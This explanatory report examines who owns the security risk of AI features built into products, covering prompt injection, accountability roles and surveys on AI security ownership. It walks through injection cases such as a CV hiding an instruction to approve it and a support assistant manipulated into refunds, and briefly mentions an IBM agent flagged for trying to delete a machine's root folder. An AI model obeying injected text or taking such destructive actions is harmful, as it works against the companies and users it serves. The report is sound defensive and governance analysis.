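# Who owns the security risk of AI components built into products

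## What does it mean to own the security risk of an AI component?

An AI component is part of a software product that uses an AI model to do a job, such as answering customers' questions, sorting documents, searching a company's records or changing a booking. Companies that ship these features rarely train the model themselves. They pay to use a model that another company hosts, download one and run it, or buy software that already contains one. As with any software, attackers can try to use the feature to harm the company or its users. Someone has to look for weaknesses, fix them and decide whether the product can be released with those that remain.

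Security staff say that whoever is responsible for a risk "owns" it, and with AI it is often unclear who that is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held public working sessions on AI and cybersecurity in 2025 and recorded, as one takeaway, a tension between fast adoption and "unclear ownership for managing AI risk". The participants chose to attend, so the remark is evidence that practitioners worry about the problem, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

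The product team designs, builds and ships a feature, and its managers judge the team by delivery and use. The platform team runs the shared technical services that product teams build on. The security team, led by the chief information security officer (CISO), sets security rules, reviews systems, watches for attacks and responds to them. These teams all work for the deploying company, which builds a model into its own product and offers that product to users. The model provider is the company that trained the model.

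### More than the model

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To make it useful in a product, developers write a prompt, which holds standing instructions for the model, and connect data, such as help pages or a customer database. They also add tools, which are functions in the software that the model can call, and credentials, which are the keys and passwords that give access to the data and tools. Here, "AI component" means the model together with all these parts. A model that can take actions through tools, such as running code, changing records or sending messages, is an agent.

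When a user types a question, the product's software combines it with the system prompt and any records it has looked up, then sends everything to the model as one piece of text. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool with the company's credentials, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model never opens the database itself, so the harm it can do depends on what the surrounding software allows.

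Published definitions draw the boundary about as widely. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count prompts, memory stores, tool interfaces, monitoring and even human operators as parts of a language model system. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft, include the supply chain and the other systems and data the AI relies on, whether an organisation builds or buys its AI. This breadth is useful because, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, the same line of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Two products that share a model can therefore carry very different risks, and a provider's tests of the model alone don't cover most of that difference.

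### Three ways to embed one

Companies that build their own AI features most often use a hosted model. The product sends text over the internet to a model on someone else's machines and gets text back. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of a customer support chatbot that uses the company's own data and calls Anthropic's Claude through an Amazon service. The deploying company writes the prompt and chooses the data and tools, but it doesn't control how the model works internally.

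A company can also download a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and run the model on machines it owns or rents. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), names Llama and Mistral as typical choices. The company gains control, but it also takes on work that a provider would otherwise do, such as running the software that serves the model, putting filters around it and monitoring it.

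The remaining route is to buy software that already has an AI feature built in. AWS gives the example of a scheduling application that drafts meeting agendas. The vendor picks the model and writes the prompt, but the buyer still decides which of its data the feature may access. Participants in a NIST session on AI for cyber defence said it is hard to tell when a tool has AI embedded in it.

Microsoft advises companies to start with bought software because it requires the least responsibility and expertise. Microsoft sells such software, but its reasoning still holds, because a company has to secure more of a component when it assembles more of it. Many products mix all three arrangements, so the company's responsibility can differ between parts of a product. How the contract splits duties with the supplier is a separate question.

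### What an attacker can reach

Anyone who can type into the feature can try to manipulate it. An attacker can also flood it with long requests to run up the bill for the deploying company, which usually pays for each one.

The connected data is exposed because, as AWS puts it, models have "no concept of access control". Any text that reaches the model may appear in an answer to any user, so the software has to filter records by the user's permissions before the model sees them. Data can leak this way without an attacker. ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious about tackling* covers a 2026 conference talk in which Vintz described a large financial institution whose internal assistant had access to strategy documents and internal communications because of a misconfiguration. The security team had set up the assistant, and thousands of employees could query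 it for material they had no right to see. Vintz did not name the institution, and Tenable sells security products, so the story is little more than an illustration.

An attacker who steals credentials can bypass the AI feature, and credentials with broader rights than the job requires increase the damage a manipulated model can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that outsiders can recover a prompt, and therefore to keep secrets out of it. A model with tools can act on a bad answer, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. The supply chain includes everything the company takes in from others, such as model files, plug-ins and software libraries. Someone who tampers with a model file before the company downloads it may be able to run code on the company's machines.

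Most of these are open to prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions hidden or typed into the text it reads. The attacker may enter the text directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it in a web page, email or document that the software later feeds to the model. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it.

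The comparison in that title explains why the problem is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a web form, and a badly built site runs them. Programmers solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that data is never run as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the company's instructions and the stranger's CV. Developers can train models to give priority to the company's instructions, mark off outside content, or scan for suspicious phrases. Each of these makes an attack less likely to succeed, but none separates instructions from data. tl;dr sec's *How to securely build product features using AI APIs*, a practitioner guide from 2023, called prevention an unsolved problem, and more than two years later David C argued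 that it may never be solved in the way SQL injection was.

Developers can limit the consequences. David C recommends fixed, non-AI controls on what the system can do, and passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A model that reads email from strangers should have only the tools one would give a stranger. Some risk remains even then, and a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate it.

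### Four things that "ownership" runs together

An executive who says that the security team owns AI risk could mean that the team does the security work, answers for the result, can stop a release, or pays for the loss. A company can assign these roles to four different people, and can easily assign only one while believing it has assigned them all.

Security work on an AI feature includes testing it, trimming its permissions and reading its logs. Managers often separate this work from accountability with a chart that names who is responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted and informed for each activity. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) suggests such a chart for security roles. CoSAI adds that every component should have exactly one accountable party. If two parties are accountable, each can assume that the other is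 watching the component.

Such a chart has no separate column for the authority to stop a release, though some companies treat it as part of "accountable". The US government makes that authority explicit in the role of *authorizing official*, which NIST defines as an official with the authority to formally assume responsibility for running an information system at an acceptable level of risk. A CISO who must explain a breach to the board but cannot delay a launch has the accountability without the authority. The same problem can arise after release, when someone may need to halt a misbehaving agent quickly. In CoSAI's sample scheme, an incident commander can order an immediate halt, and the CISO or another executive is responsible for an emergency shutdown.

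Law and contracts determine who pays for a failure more than organisation charts do. CoSAI cites the case of Air Canada, which had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot gave the customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, but the case shows that a company offering an AI feature to the public can be made to pay when it fails. CoSAI leaves liability out of its own scheme and refers companies to regulation and contracts. Within a company, the team whose choice caused the loss may not be the one whose budget covers it.

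The usual definition of a risk owner combines two of the four. The International Organization for Standardization's wording, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* entry, is a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". It doesn't specify who does the work or who pays, and it allows the owner to be an "entity", which could be a whole department. The stricter sense is more useful for AI components: a risk owner is a named person who decides whether to reduce, accept or avoid a risk and answers for that decision.

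### Review and acceptance

The information for that decision comes from a security review, an examination of a system's design and defences before release or after a significant change. Reviewers trace which data and tools the model can reach, work out what an attacker might do with each, test the defences and give the product team a list of weaknesses. For a system that uses tools, David C suggests judging the possible damage by the worst that could happen if the attacker had those tools directly. A rewritten prompt or a new model version can change how the component behaves, so a review can go out of date even if the rest of the product's code stays the same.

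The product team fixes some of the weaknesses. For the rest, a company needs risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision to run a system with a known weakness, signed by someone with the authority to make it. NIST distinguishes inherent risk, which exists before management does anything about it, from the residual risk left afterwards, and says the actual residual risk should be no higher than the organisation's target. If it is higher, the organisation can add defences, openly raise the target or leave the system switched off. Under NIST's definition for government, a senior official authorises the system's operation and explicitly accepts the risk on the basis of agreed security controls.

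Companies routinely accept some risks because no company can afford to fix everything, but it matters who makes that decision. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) notes that risk owners might accept some risks near the end of a financial quarter to cut expenses and raise profits. A manager with a quarterly target may accept more risk than the customers whose data is at stake would. NIST also advises treating many lower-level decisions as provisional, because senior leaders understand the combined effect on matters such as revenue, reputation and regulation and may recommend a different approach.

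No known defence fully prevents prompt injection, so a company that ships an AI component that reads outsiders' text is shipping a product with a known weakness. In practice, the company has accepted that risk, whether or not anyone has formally signed off on it.

### An example: the support assistant

Suppose a company sells billing software to small businesses. Its product team adds a support assistant, a chat window where customers can ask about their invoices. The assistant calls a hosted model, reads customer records and can issue refunds. The records include earlier support messages, so the model reads text that customers wrote. An attacker could therefore inject an instruction through a support message to try to get another customer's data or misuse the refund tool.

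Many people work on this assistant. According to ITPro, Vintz said that in large companies, data scientists usually own the models, an operations team owns the pipeline that puts them into service, the product team owns the integration and lawyers own compliance, with security staff "at the end of the line". A company that rents its model may have no data scientists involved, but the work is just as spread out across teams.

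| Team | Its part in the assistant |
|---|---|
| Product team | Writes the prompt, chooses the tools, ships the feature |
| Platform team | Runs the connection to the hosted model and keeps its access key |
| Data team | Maintains the customer records |
| Payments team | Runs the refund system that the assistant calls |
| Customer support | Takes over difficult conversations and hears complaints first |
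| Legal and purchasing | Agree the contract with the model provider |
| Security team | Sets company-wide rules and watches for attacks |

CoSAI works through a similar case, in which prompt injection makes a customer chatbot expose personal data. It assigns some accountability to the suppliers. It holds the application developer accountable for checking inputs and limiting data access, and the deploying organisation accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and preparing for incidents. The billing company is both developer and deployer, so it has both sets of duties. That doesn't identify a responsible person within the company, and which team should carry each duty is still to be settled.

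Every team in the table could do its own job well and leave these questions open, because nobody has told any of them to answer:

- Who checks that the assistant can read only the records of the customer it is talking to?
- Who sets the largest refund it can issue without a person's approval?
- Who must approve a new prompt or model version before customers use it?
- Who reads the assistant's logs, and would that person recognise an injection attempt?
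- Who can switch off the refund tool at three in the morning without first finding the product manager?
- Who has signed for the injection risk that remains?
- Whose budget covers the refunds that should never have gone out?

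## Who is in charge of AI security in companies today?

Since 2024, security companies, trade bodies and governments have surveyed thousands of people about who is in charge of AI security in companies. The reported share of companies where the CISO or the security team is in charge ranges from 7% to 96%, mostly because the sponsors asked different questions and surveyed different groups of people.

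### AI governance by company size

The most detailed figures come from a 2026 benchmark by IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, an executive search firm. The benchmark covers how companies organise security, and 514 CISOs answered its new questions about AI. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports which executive they named as primarily accountable for AI governance. "AI governance" is a loose term, but it usually means a company's rules on which AI it uses, for what purposes and with whose approval.

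| Company's yearly revenue | CISOs who answered | Executive named most often | CISO's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | CISO, 26% | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | Chief information officer, 38% | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI, 22% | 7% |

Chief information officers (CIOs), who run their companies' IT, also came second at the smallest companies, with 20%, and at the largest, with 18%.

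If the 514 CISOs were a random sample of their peers, the drop in the CISO's share from 26% to 7% would be far too large to be due to chance. Which role ranks first in the largest companies is much less certain. With 73 respondents, 22% is 16 people and 18% is 13, so a few different answers would have put the CIO first. Small companies have fewer executives to choose from, which may be why the job goes to the CISO there, though the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

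Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs, depending on company size, said that no single executive is accountable. The share hardly changes with size, so a shortage of executives can't be the main cause. Hinton's headline shortens the finding to "no executive", but CISOs could also have given this answer at a company where a committee holds the job or two executives share it. Such a company has people working on AI governance but lacks the single accountable party that CoSAI recommends for each component.

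Boards are further behind. Only 21% of the companies with revenue of $10 billion or more have a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, compared with 9% of smaller companies. Between 43% and 48% have no plans for one. Board oversight of cyber security in general is also thin. In the UK, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official survey by the science ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office, found that 31% of businesses had someone at board level responsible for cyber security. Among large businesses it was 68%.

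### The head of AI security

Hinton reports that 65% of companies in the top revenue band have a head of AI security, meaning a security leader responsible for AI risk. Of all companies in that band, 18% have a dedicated head and 47% combine the job with another leadership role. Among companies with revenue under $1 billion, the figures are 6% and 38%. Nick Kakolowski, who directs research at IANS, told Hinton that it was the new role respondents mentioned most often.

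The published figures show how widely companies use the title, but not whether the person who holds it can delay a release or has any staff. At nearly half of the largest companies, the head of AI security also has another job. Artico makes money by filling security posts, so it benefits when companies believe they need a new one.

Even so, the benchmark shows that at the largest companies, one executive usually decides which AI the company will use and someone else has to secure it. The CISO is rarely responsible for AI governance at these companies, yet most of them have a security leader for AI.

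### Who does the securing

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, surveyed 300 IT and security professionals online in summer 2025 for *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). In 53% of their organisations, the security team takes the lead in protecting AI. Google commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

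In the same survey, by contrast, decisions about deploying AI are spread across dedicated AI teams, IT departments and cross-functional groups, according to Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*, a trade-press account of the results. A security team in such a company has to protect systems that several other groups choose and install. The 53% figure doesn't show whether the security team can refuse any of those systems.

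A survey from the same summer came out very differently. Acuvity AI (2025), a company that sells software for governing and monitoring AI, announced that CISOs ranked only fourth in responsibility for AI security. Proofpoint, a larger security company, has since reissued the full results. Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) gives the question as "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?" Respondents could choose one answer:

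- CIO or IT organisation: 29%
- Chief data officer: 17.4%
- Infrastructure or operations team: 15%
- CISO or security organisation: 14.5%
- Chief technology officer or engineering: 12.3%
- Shared responsibility: 10.1%

In August and September 2025, Acuvity asked who is in charge of AI security in a survey of about 275 senior people in security, IT, risk and compliance at US companies with more than 500 employees. Third and fourth place are half a percentage point apart, or one or two respondents. The CIO's two-to-one lead over the CISO is more reliable. It might be even larger, because in many companies the infrastructure team is part of the IT organisation the CIO runs.

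The write-up also calls for some caution, because its summary page reports that 39% of organisations "lack any form of AI governance", while the chart behind that number shows only 3% with none. The other 36% had either ad hoc practices or a defined framework, but the summary counted them as having no governance.

The most quoted figure for how often no one owns AI risk comes from Mindgard's *Shadow AI is a Blind Spot in Enterprise Security* (2025). Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, surveyed more than 500 people in person at two security trade shows in 2025, the RSA Conference in San Francisco and Infosecurity Europe in London. Asked who owns AI risk in their organisation, 39% said no one and 38% named the security team. Fewer named data science teams (17%), senior executives (16%) or legal or compliance staff (15%).

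Those shares add up to 125%, so people could apparently give more than one answer. Mindgard also describes the question inconsistently, first presenting the answers as who does own the risk and later writing of the 15% who think compliance *should* lead. Most of its other questions were about employees' own use of tools such as ChatGPT, so respondents may have been thinking of that rather than AI inside the products their companies sell. The 39% is reasonable evidence that many security staff could not name an owner, but a poor estimate of how many companies lack one.

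### Why the answers conflict

Three more surveys add to the range of answers. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 people in those professions who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error. Of these, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the CIO or chief technology officer, and 13% the CISO, while 20% did not know. *The CISO Report*, from Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring and security software, reports that 96% of the 650 CISOs it surveyed oversee AI governance and risk. In a separate Splunk survey of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of monitoring AI (Palmer, 2026, *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*).

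| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | CISO or security team | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico, reported by Hinton | 514 CISOs | Accountability for AI governance | 7–26% | 15–19% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 300 IT and security professionals | Leading the protection of AI | 53% | – |
| Acuvity, reissued by Proofpoint | About 275 senior US managers | Primary responsibility for AI security | 14.5% | 10.1% (shared) |
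| Mindgard | 500+ trade-show visitors | Ownership of AI risk | 38% | 39% |
| ISACA | 3,400+ audit, security and privacy staff | Responsibility after harm | 13% | 20% (don't know) |
| Splunk | 650 CISOs | Overseeing AI governance and risk | 96% | – |
| Splunk, reported by Palmer | 2,050 operations staff and engineers | Monitoring AI | – | 38% |

The middle column explains much of the difference between the findings. At the billing company with the support assistant, the CIO might approve the use of a hosted model, the security team might test the assistant, the product team might release it, and the chief executive might have to answer to customers after a leak. IANS would then record the CIO, the Cloud Security Alliance the security team, and ISACA the executives. All three would be right, but none would show whether anyone owned the other jobs.

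The results also depend on how the surveys were worded. Several people can "oversee" AI governance, so a CISO who sits on the AI committee can truthfully tell Splunk yes. IANS asked about primary accountability, which only one person can hold, and far fewer CISOs claim it. Acuvity's published answers include "shared responsibility" but not "nobody", so its survey could not have found many companies without an owner, even if many existed.

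Survey answers may also depend on who replies, because people know their own department best and may credit it with more responsibility than others would. The Alliance surveyed IT and security professionals, and the security team ranked first. Acuvity's respondents included CIOs, chief data officers and CISOs, but its published method doesn't give the number of each, so its ranking could partly reflect who responded. In Splunk's survey of engineers and operations staff, 42% said their main difficulty in monitoring AI was that a different team was responsible for it. This bias doesn't explain every result, because the CISOs of the largest companies seldom named themselves to IANS. Their low figure is more believable because professional pride would have raised it.

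Surveys of CISOs also leave out companies that don't have one. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 49% of organisations had a CISO in 2026, up from 31% in 2023. For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), interviewers telephoned British firms and asked for the person responsible for cyber security. The people they reached included heads of IT, operations directors, business development managers and office managers. It makes little sense to ask whether the CISO or the CIO owns AI security in a firm where, say, an office manager is responsible for cyber security.

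Answers can also vary by location. In the European part of ISACA's poll, 38% of respondents named the board or an executive as accountable for harm, ten points above the worldwide figure. The share who didn't know was 20% in both.

Finally, many of the survey sponsors have something to sell in this area. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security software, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and reported that 73% had internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. Its figure a year earlier for "internal debate" about which team should control AI security was 76%. Neither figure measures how many companies lack an owner, because two departments can argue about a job that one of them already holds. Mindgard and Acuvity also sell AI security products, and ISACA used the announcement of its poll to promote new AI credentials. These interests don't make the numbers false, but they affect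 which questions the sponsors ask and which results they headline.

Despite these differences, every sponsor that let respondents report an unclear owner found that a sizeable minority did so, from about one in ten to about two in five. For governance, the IANS figure of 15% to 19% deserves the most weight, because CISOs are well placed to know whether an executive holds the job. The 38% in Splunk's survey of operations staff suggests that gaps are more common in day-to-day work such as monitoring.

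### Checks before release

More companies now assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, though they can do this without agreeing on who owns the security risk. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the share of organisations with a process for these assessments rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. About a third have no process.

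A rise of 27 points in a year is large, and part of it could come from a change in who answered, but it fits the spread of AI policies and AI security roles. Whether a company checks periodically or only once matters because a single check covers only the version it first released, and its customers may be using a different one.

Official British figures are much lower. In the survey Ipsos carried out for DSIT and the Home Office between August and December 2025, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Only 24% of those businesses had any cyber security practices for managing its risks. The share was 27% among charities that were using, adopting or considering AI.

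The two results are compatible because the surveys sampled different kinds of companies. DSIT and the Home Office used a sample that represents all UK businesses, most of which are very small. Their 24% figure also covers firms still considering AI, which have had less reason to write rules for it. The World Economic Forum surveyed a more international and corporate group, including employers with more than 100,000 staff. Its figure is a better guide to large companies, and the British figure is a reason not to apply it to other businesses.

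The British data do not establish a decline. DSIT's telephone survey in early 2024 found that 47% of firms using AI had no AI-specific security practices and 13% were unsure, which leaves 40% that had some. However, the survey covered selected sectors, deliberately included extra medium and large firms, and completed interviews with only 3% of the businesses it called. DSIT warned that the results did not represent businesses in general.

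These checks may not be thorough. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports on a survey of 113 CISOs, separate from the benchmark of 514. Two-thirds of their organisations had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% had not done adversarial testing, in which testers attack the AI system as a hostile user would, and 37% said it was not currently a priority. Only 19% had measures in place to detect and defend against prompt injection.

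A review can therefore count as a pre-deployment check even if nobody tries to break the system. Someone might read the supplier's security documents, confirm where the data goes and approve the tool. That is useful for a bought meeting assistant, but for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can issue refunds, it would not test the most obvious attack, a message written to make the agent issue a refund it shouldn't.

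### Confidence depends on where people sit

Executives are more confident than mid-level practitioners that their organisation has AI risk under control. In June 2026 the security company Heimdal published a survey of 1,000 IT professionals in the US and the UK. Among US respondents, 29% of top executives and vice-presidents said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of mid-level practitioners. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%. Heimdal reports that both gaps are statistically significant.

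These figures compare executives and practitioners across the whole sample, not executives and their own staff. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences between employers, rather than from the divide within organisations that Heimdal describes. The gap also doesn't show which group is right. Practitioners see failures that never reach a board report, while executives may know of contracts, insurance or planned spending that practitioners don't. Both figures are also low, which is at least as important as the gap. Even among US executives, about seven in ten did not say the risk was under control.

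Other surveys show the same mixture of awareness and doubt. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 70% said their leaders were moderately or fully aware of what AI means for security, but 73% were neutral or not confident about their organisation's ability to carry out an AI security strategy. ISACA asked a narrower question, about the ability to investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. 43% had high confidence in this ability, and 27% had little or none.

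In another survey of CISOs, run in April and May 2026, IANS and Artico examined which factors are associated with confidence. Security Today (2026) reports that CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their present risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with immature programmes. Their expectations for the next two years instead tracked how they rated senior leaders' understanding of AI risk, which 80% of optimists called fair or good, compared with 48% of pessimists. Kakolowski, quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, said long-term confidence also depends on knowing who answers for AI governance and on whether the security team has enough resources to do its part.

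The survey doesn't show that naming an owner lowers the risk, because the CISOs rated both their programmes and their risk, and nobody compared the ratings with test results or incidents. A CISO who has built a programme has reason to think it works. Heimdal's data also suggest that confidence is a weak measure of safety. Among UK teams with full visibility into how their organisation uses AI, 56% named data leakage as a top concern, against 27% of teams with no visibility. Teams that cannot see a problem may report less worry about it.

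### From a company's answer to one product

These surveys all describe whole organisations, but a large company may run many AI components under different arrangements. Suppose the billing company tells IANS that its CIO is accountable for AI governance, and tells the World Economic Forum that it checks AI tools before deployment. Both answers could be true even if the support assistant went live as a small update to an existing help page, unchecked and without the CIO's knowledge. People can only report on the components they know about, so a security team's answers will leave out features that bypassed the team.

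The term "AI tools" is also broad. A respondent may be thinking of the chatbot that staff use to draft emails, a security product with AI in it, or a feature sold to customers. In DSIT's 2024 survey, buying external or ready-made software was the most common route to every type of AI, and firms named ChatGPT more often than any other product. Results like these provide little information about companies that build a model into a product they sell.

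For a single product, its own records are better evidence than surveys: the date of the last security review and the version it covered, the name on the risk acceptance, and the list of people who can turn the feature off. The survey question closest to that level of detail is in ISACA's poll, which asked how quickly respondents could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of the respondents, 32% said within an hour, 7% said it would take longer, and 56% did not know. Some of them were auditors and privacy staff, who would not normally halt a system themselves.

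## Why do AI components reach products without security oversight?

Surveys can show that many companies have no clear owner for AI security, but not how a feature reached customers without one. Interviews with people who build and test AI systems are more useful for that. Interviewees describe builders who have never worked with the security team, defence work that no manager has assigned, and release dates that leave no time for it. Few of these studies were specifically about the security of language models inside products. Some were about older kinds of AI, and others about harmful content or employees' own use of chatbots.

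### What model builders said before language models were common

All 28 organisations interviewed for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) said AI security mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. At each organisation, Microsoft researchers asked the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of securing the infrastructure about attacks on their machine learning systems. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees and ten were in cybersecurity, so the sample should have been better prepared than most. One security analyst said that phishing and malware were the main threat and that attacks on AI looked "futuristic". Most organisations said they lacked the right tools, although the paper gives the number as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another.

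In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why this protection is lacking. They interviewed 21 people who built models or prepared data for them, mostly data scientists and engineers. They recruited participants on Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid them $89 for a 90-minute interview. The advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting mainly people interested in it. Participants had between one and 14 years' experience, and their models did jobs such as forecasting sales, valuing property and transcribing calls.

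The interviewers first asked about each person's work and waited to see whether security came up. Later they asked about adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks that fool a model with crafted inputs, corrupt the data it learns from or extract private information from it. Nearly half the participants did not know about such attacks. Only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks. The study identifies obstacles but doesn't measure how common they are, and Mink and colleagues warn that freelancers on Upwork may not represent the whole profession.

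Both studies date from before most companies built language models into products. Most of the organisations trained their own models, and the researchers did not discuss prompt injection. A product team that rents a model and writes a prompt may have no data scientist. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of the research, finds that generative AI remains under-studied and that it is unclear whether earlier findings about accountability apply to it.

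The best later evidence is *The Perils of Agency*, for which Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who worked on agents that customers or staff use. Each developer ranked five risks to their product, then picked one that the team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes and the controls against it. The study covers one company, and its "risks" include slow or inaccurate answers as well as attacks. It also recruited only people who had worked on reducing risks, so they were probably more alert to risks than the average developer. Many of them still described the same obstacles as the freelancers.

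### Builders and security staff work apart

One of Mink and colleagues' participants, a data scientist and manager who worked on models for a bank, called the security team "relatively isolated" and said the two teams had never shared a project. The groups that built different parts of a system were often just as separate. Data scientists did not know how colleagues had collected or protected the data they trained on, and a data engineer knew little about the models the data was for. One participant trained models on clients' data without checking it because the clients had supplied it.

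This separation matters because an attack can enter in one team's area and do its damage in another's. If someone plants misleading examples in a model's training data, the attack enters during data collection, the defence belongs there or in training, and the effect appears only once customers use the model. A team that sees only one of these stages can't work out the whole threat.

Prompt injection crosses team boundaries in the same way. At the billing company with the support assistant, the attacker's text would arrive through the customer support system, pass through the product team's prompt and trigger a payment in the payments team's system. The payments team may have built its refund tool assuming only trained staff would use it, while the product team may assume the tool rejects improper requests.

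Distance from the security team also stops people from learning about security. Participants picked up new methods from colleagues and company events, but only one of the 21 had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security. None recalled the security team taking part in an event for data scientists. Their compulsory security courses covered topics such as passwords and phishing.

Lee and colleagues found that agents can make the problem worse, because developers assemble them from parts that other teams own. One developer's product combined agents from several teams, so it was hard to tell who was responsible when an action failed. Another developer's agent relied on a tool with a vulnerability that the tool's owners did not prioritize fixing. The developer's team couldn't fix the tool and had to find ways around it. The separation at IBM was not complete, though, since a security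 team there flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which holds everything on a machine.

### Nobody has the job, and everyone thinks someone else does

When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for security, one participant answered, "There's no person as such, responsible for the security". Another said that nobody at the companies they had worked for cared about protecting models from hackers. Only one participant reported that a dedicated team handled attacks on models.

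Without an assigned owner, the work depended on personal conscience. One participant removed private information from a dataset without being asked, and another spoke of "a code of honor". Others did only what their role required. When the interviewers raised defences against attacks on models, several participants passed the duty on:

- A data engineer working on logistics: "It's not my problem, actually". It was the security programmer's job.
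- A data scientist who predicted property prices: if the model caused a bug, that was for web development.
- An analyst forecasting a country's economy: "it's already the job of the security guys or the IT guys".
- A software engineer classifying survey respondents: the owner of the company would be responsible for a breach.

Mink and colleagues note that participants named these people whether or not the people named knew anything about machine learning. A web developer who has never heard of an attack on a model is unlikely to look for one. The bank's data scientist expected the security team to stop an attack before it reached the models. But the bank's clients could send the models inputs and receive answers, so a dishonest client could try to extract private data without breaking in.

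Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected popular machine learning toolkits to be safe against attack because large companies such as Google and Facebook published them. One organisation that used machine learning as a service expected its provider to supply algorithms that could withstand attacks. A model builder could therefore rely on the security team while the security team relied on a supplier that might not have promised security to either of them.

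In the IBM interviews, 15 of the 35 developers also described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their job. One said, "I'm the tech guy", and left what he couldn't make reproducible to the organisation. Nine said that agents were too new for their organisations to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often leave security to the model, through vague instructions in the prompt, or to end users who can't fully judge the risk.

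*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) uses a theoretical model of engineering teams in which the weak points are largely the places where parts of a system meet, because no role owns them. One example is the definition of what a tool may do when an agent calls it. The paper does not claim that real teams behave this way, but its result matches the complaint of the IBM developer whose agent depended on another team's vulnerable tool.

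### Deadlines, cost and accuracy come first

Even people who know about an attack may lack the time or money to prevent it. The logistics engineer in Mink and colleagues' study said that projects ran on very short schedules, with "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". A data scientist in military intelligence estimated that proper protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year, which small companies can't spend on one model.

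Some defences also make a model less accurate, and participants disagreed about whether that was acceptable. The logistics engineer thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the project would otherwise collapse. The economic analyst said that a bank loses money when its predictions get worse, so the security staff should adapt rather than the people building the models.

In a newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals online, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cyber security. About two-thirds thought security practices would mainly affect a model's accuracy, while the rest were divided between the time it takes and its overall performance. These answers are consistent with the earlier evidence but add little to it, because 12 people, some recruited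 three years before publication, can't represent the industry in 2026.

For agents, security more often conflicts with usefulness. Twelve of the IBM developers described trade-offs between performance and risk reduction, because restricting an agent's tools or data also limits what it can do for the user. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that controls require, ten competing business priorities, and nine time pressure. These counts include only the people who raised each point in conversation, so others might have agreed if asked.

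Nine of the IBM developers described limits on which data or tools an agent could use, and 11 described filters on an agent's inputs or outputs. These are more protections than the freelancers had used, but the two samples are too different to establish a trend. Thirteen developers complained that mature controls for agents did not yet exist. Several available controls used a second language model to check the first, so the check could itself be unreliable.

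Deadlines do the most damage to security work scheduled just before them. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. Ren and colleagues call this "the last pass". A serious finding at that stage can mean expensive rework and a late launch, so managers have a reason to hope the testers find nothing.

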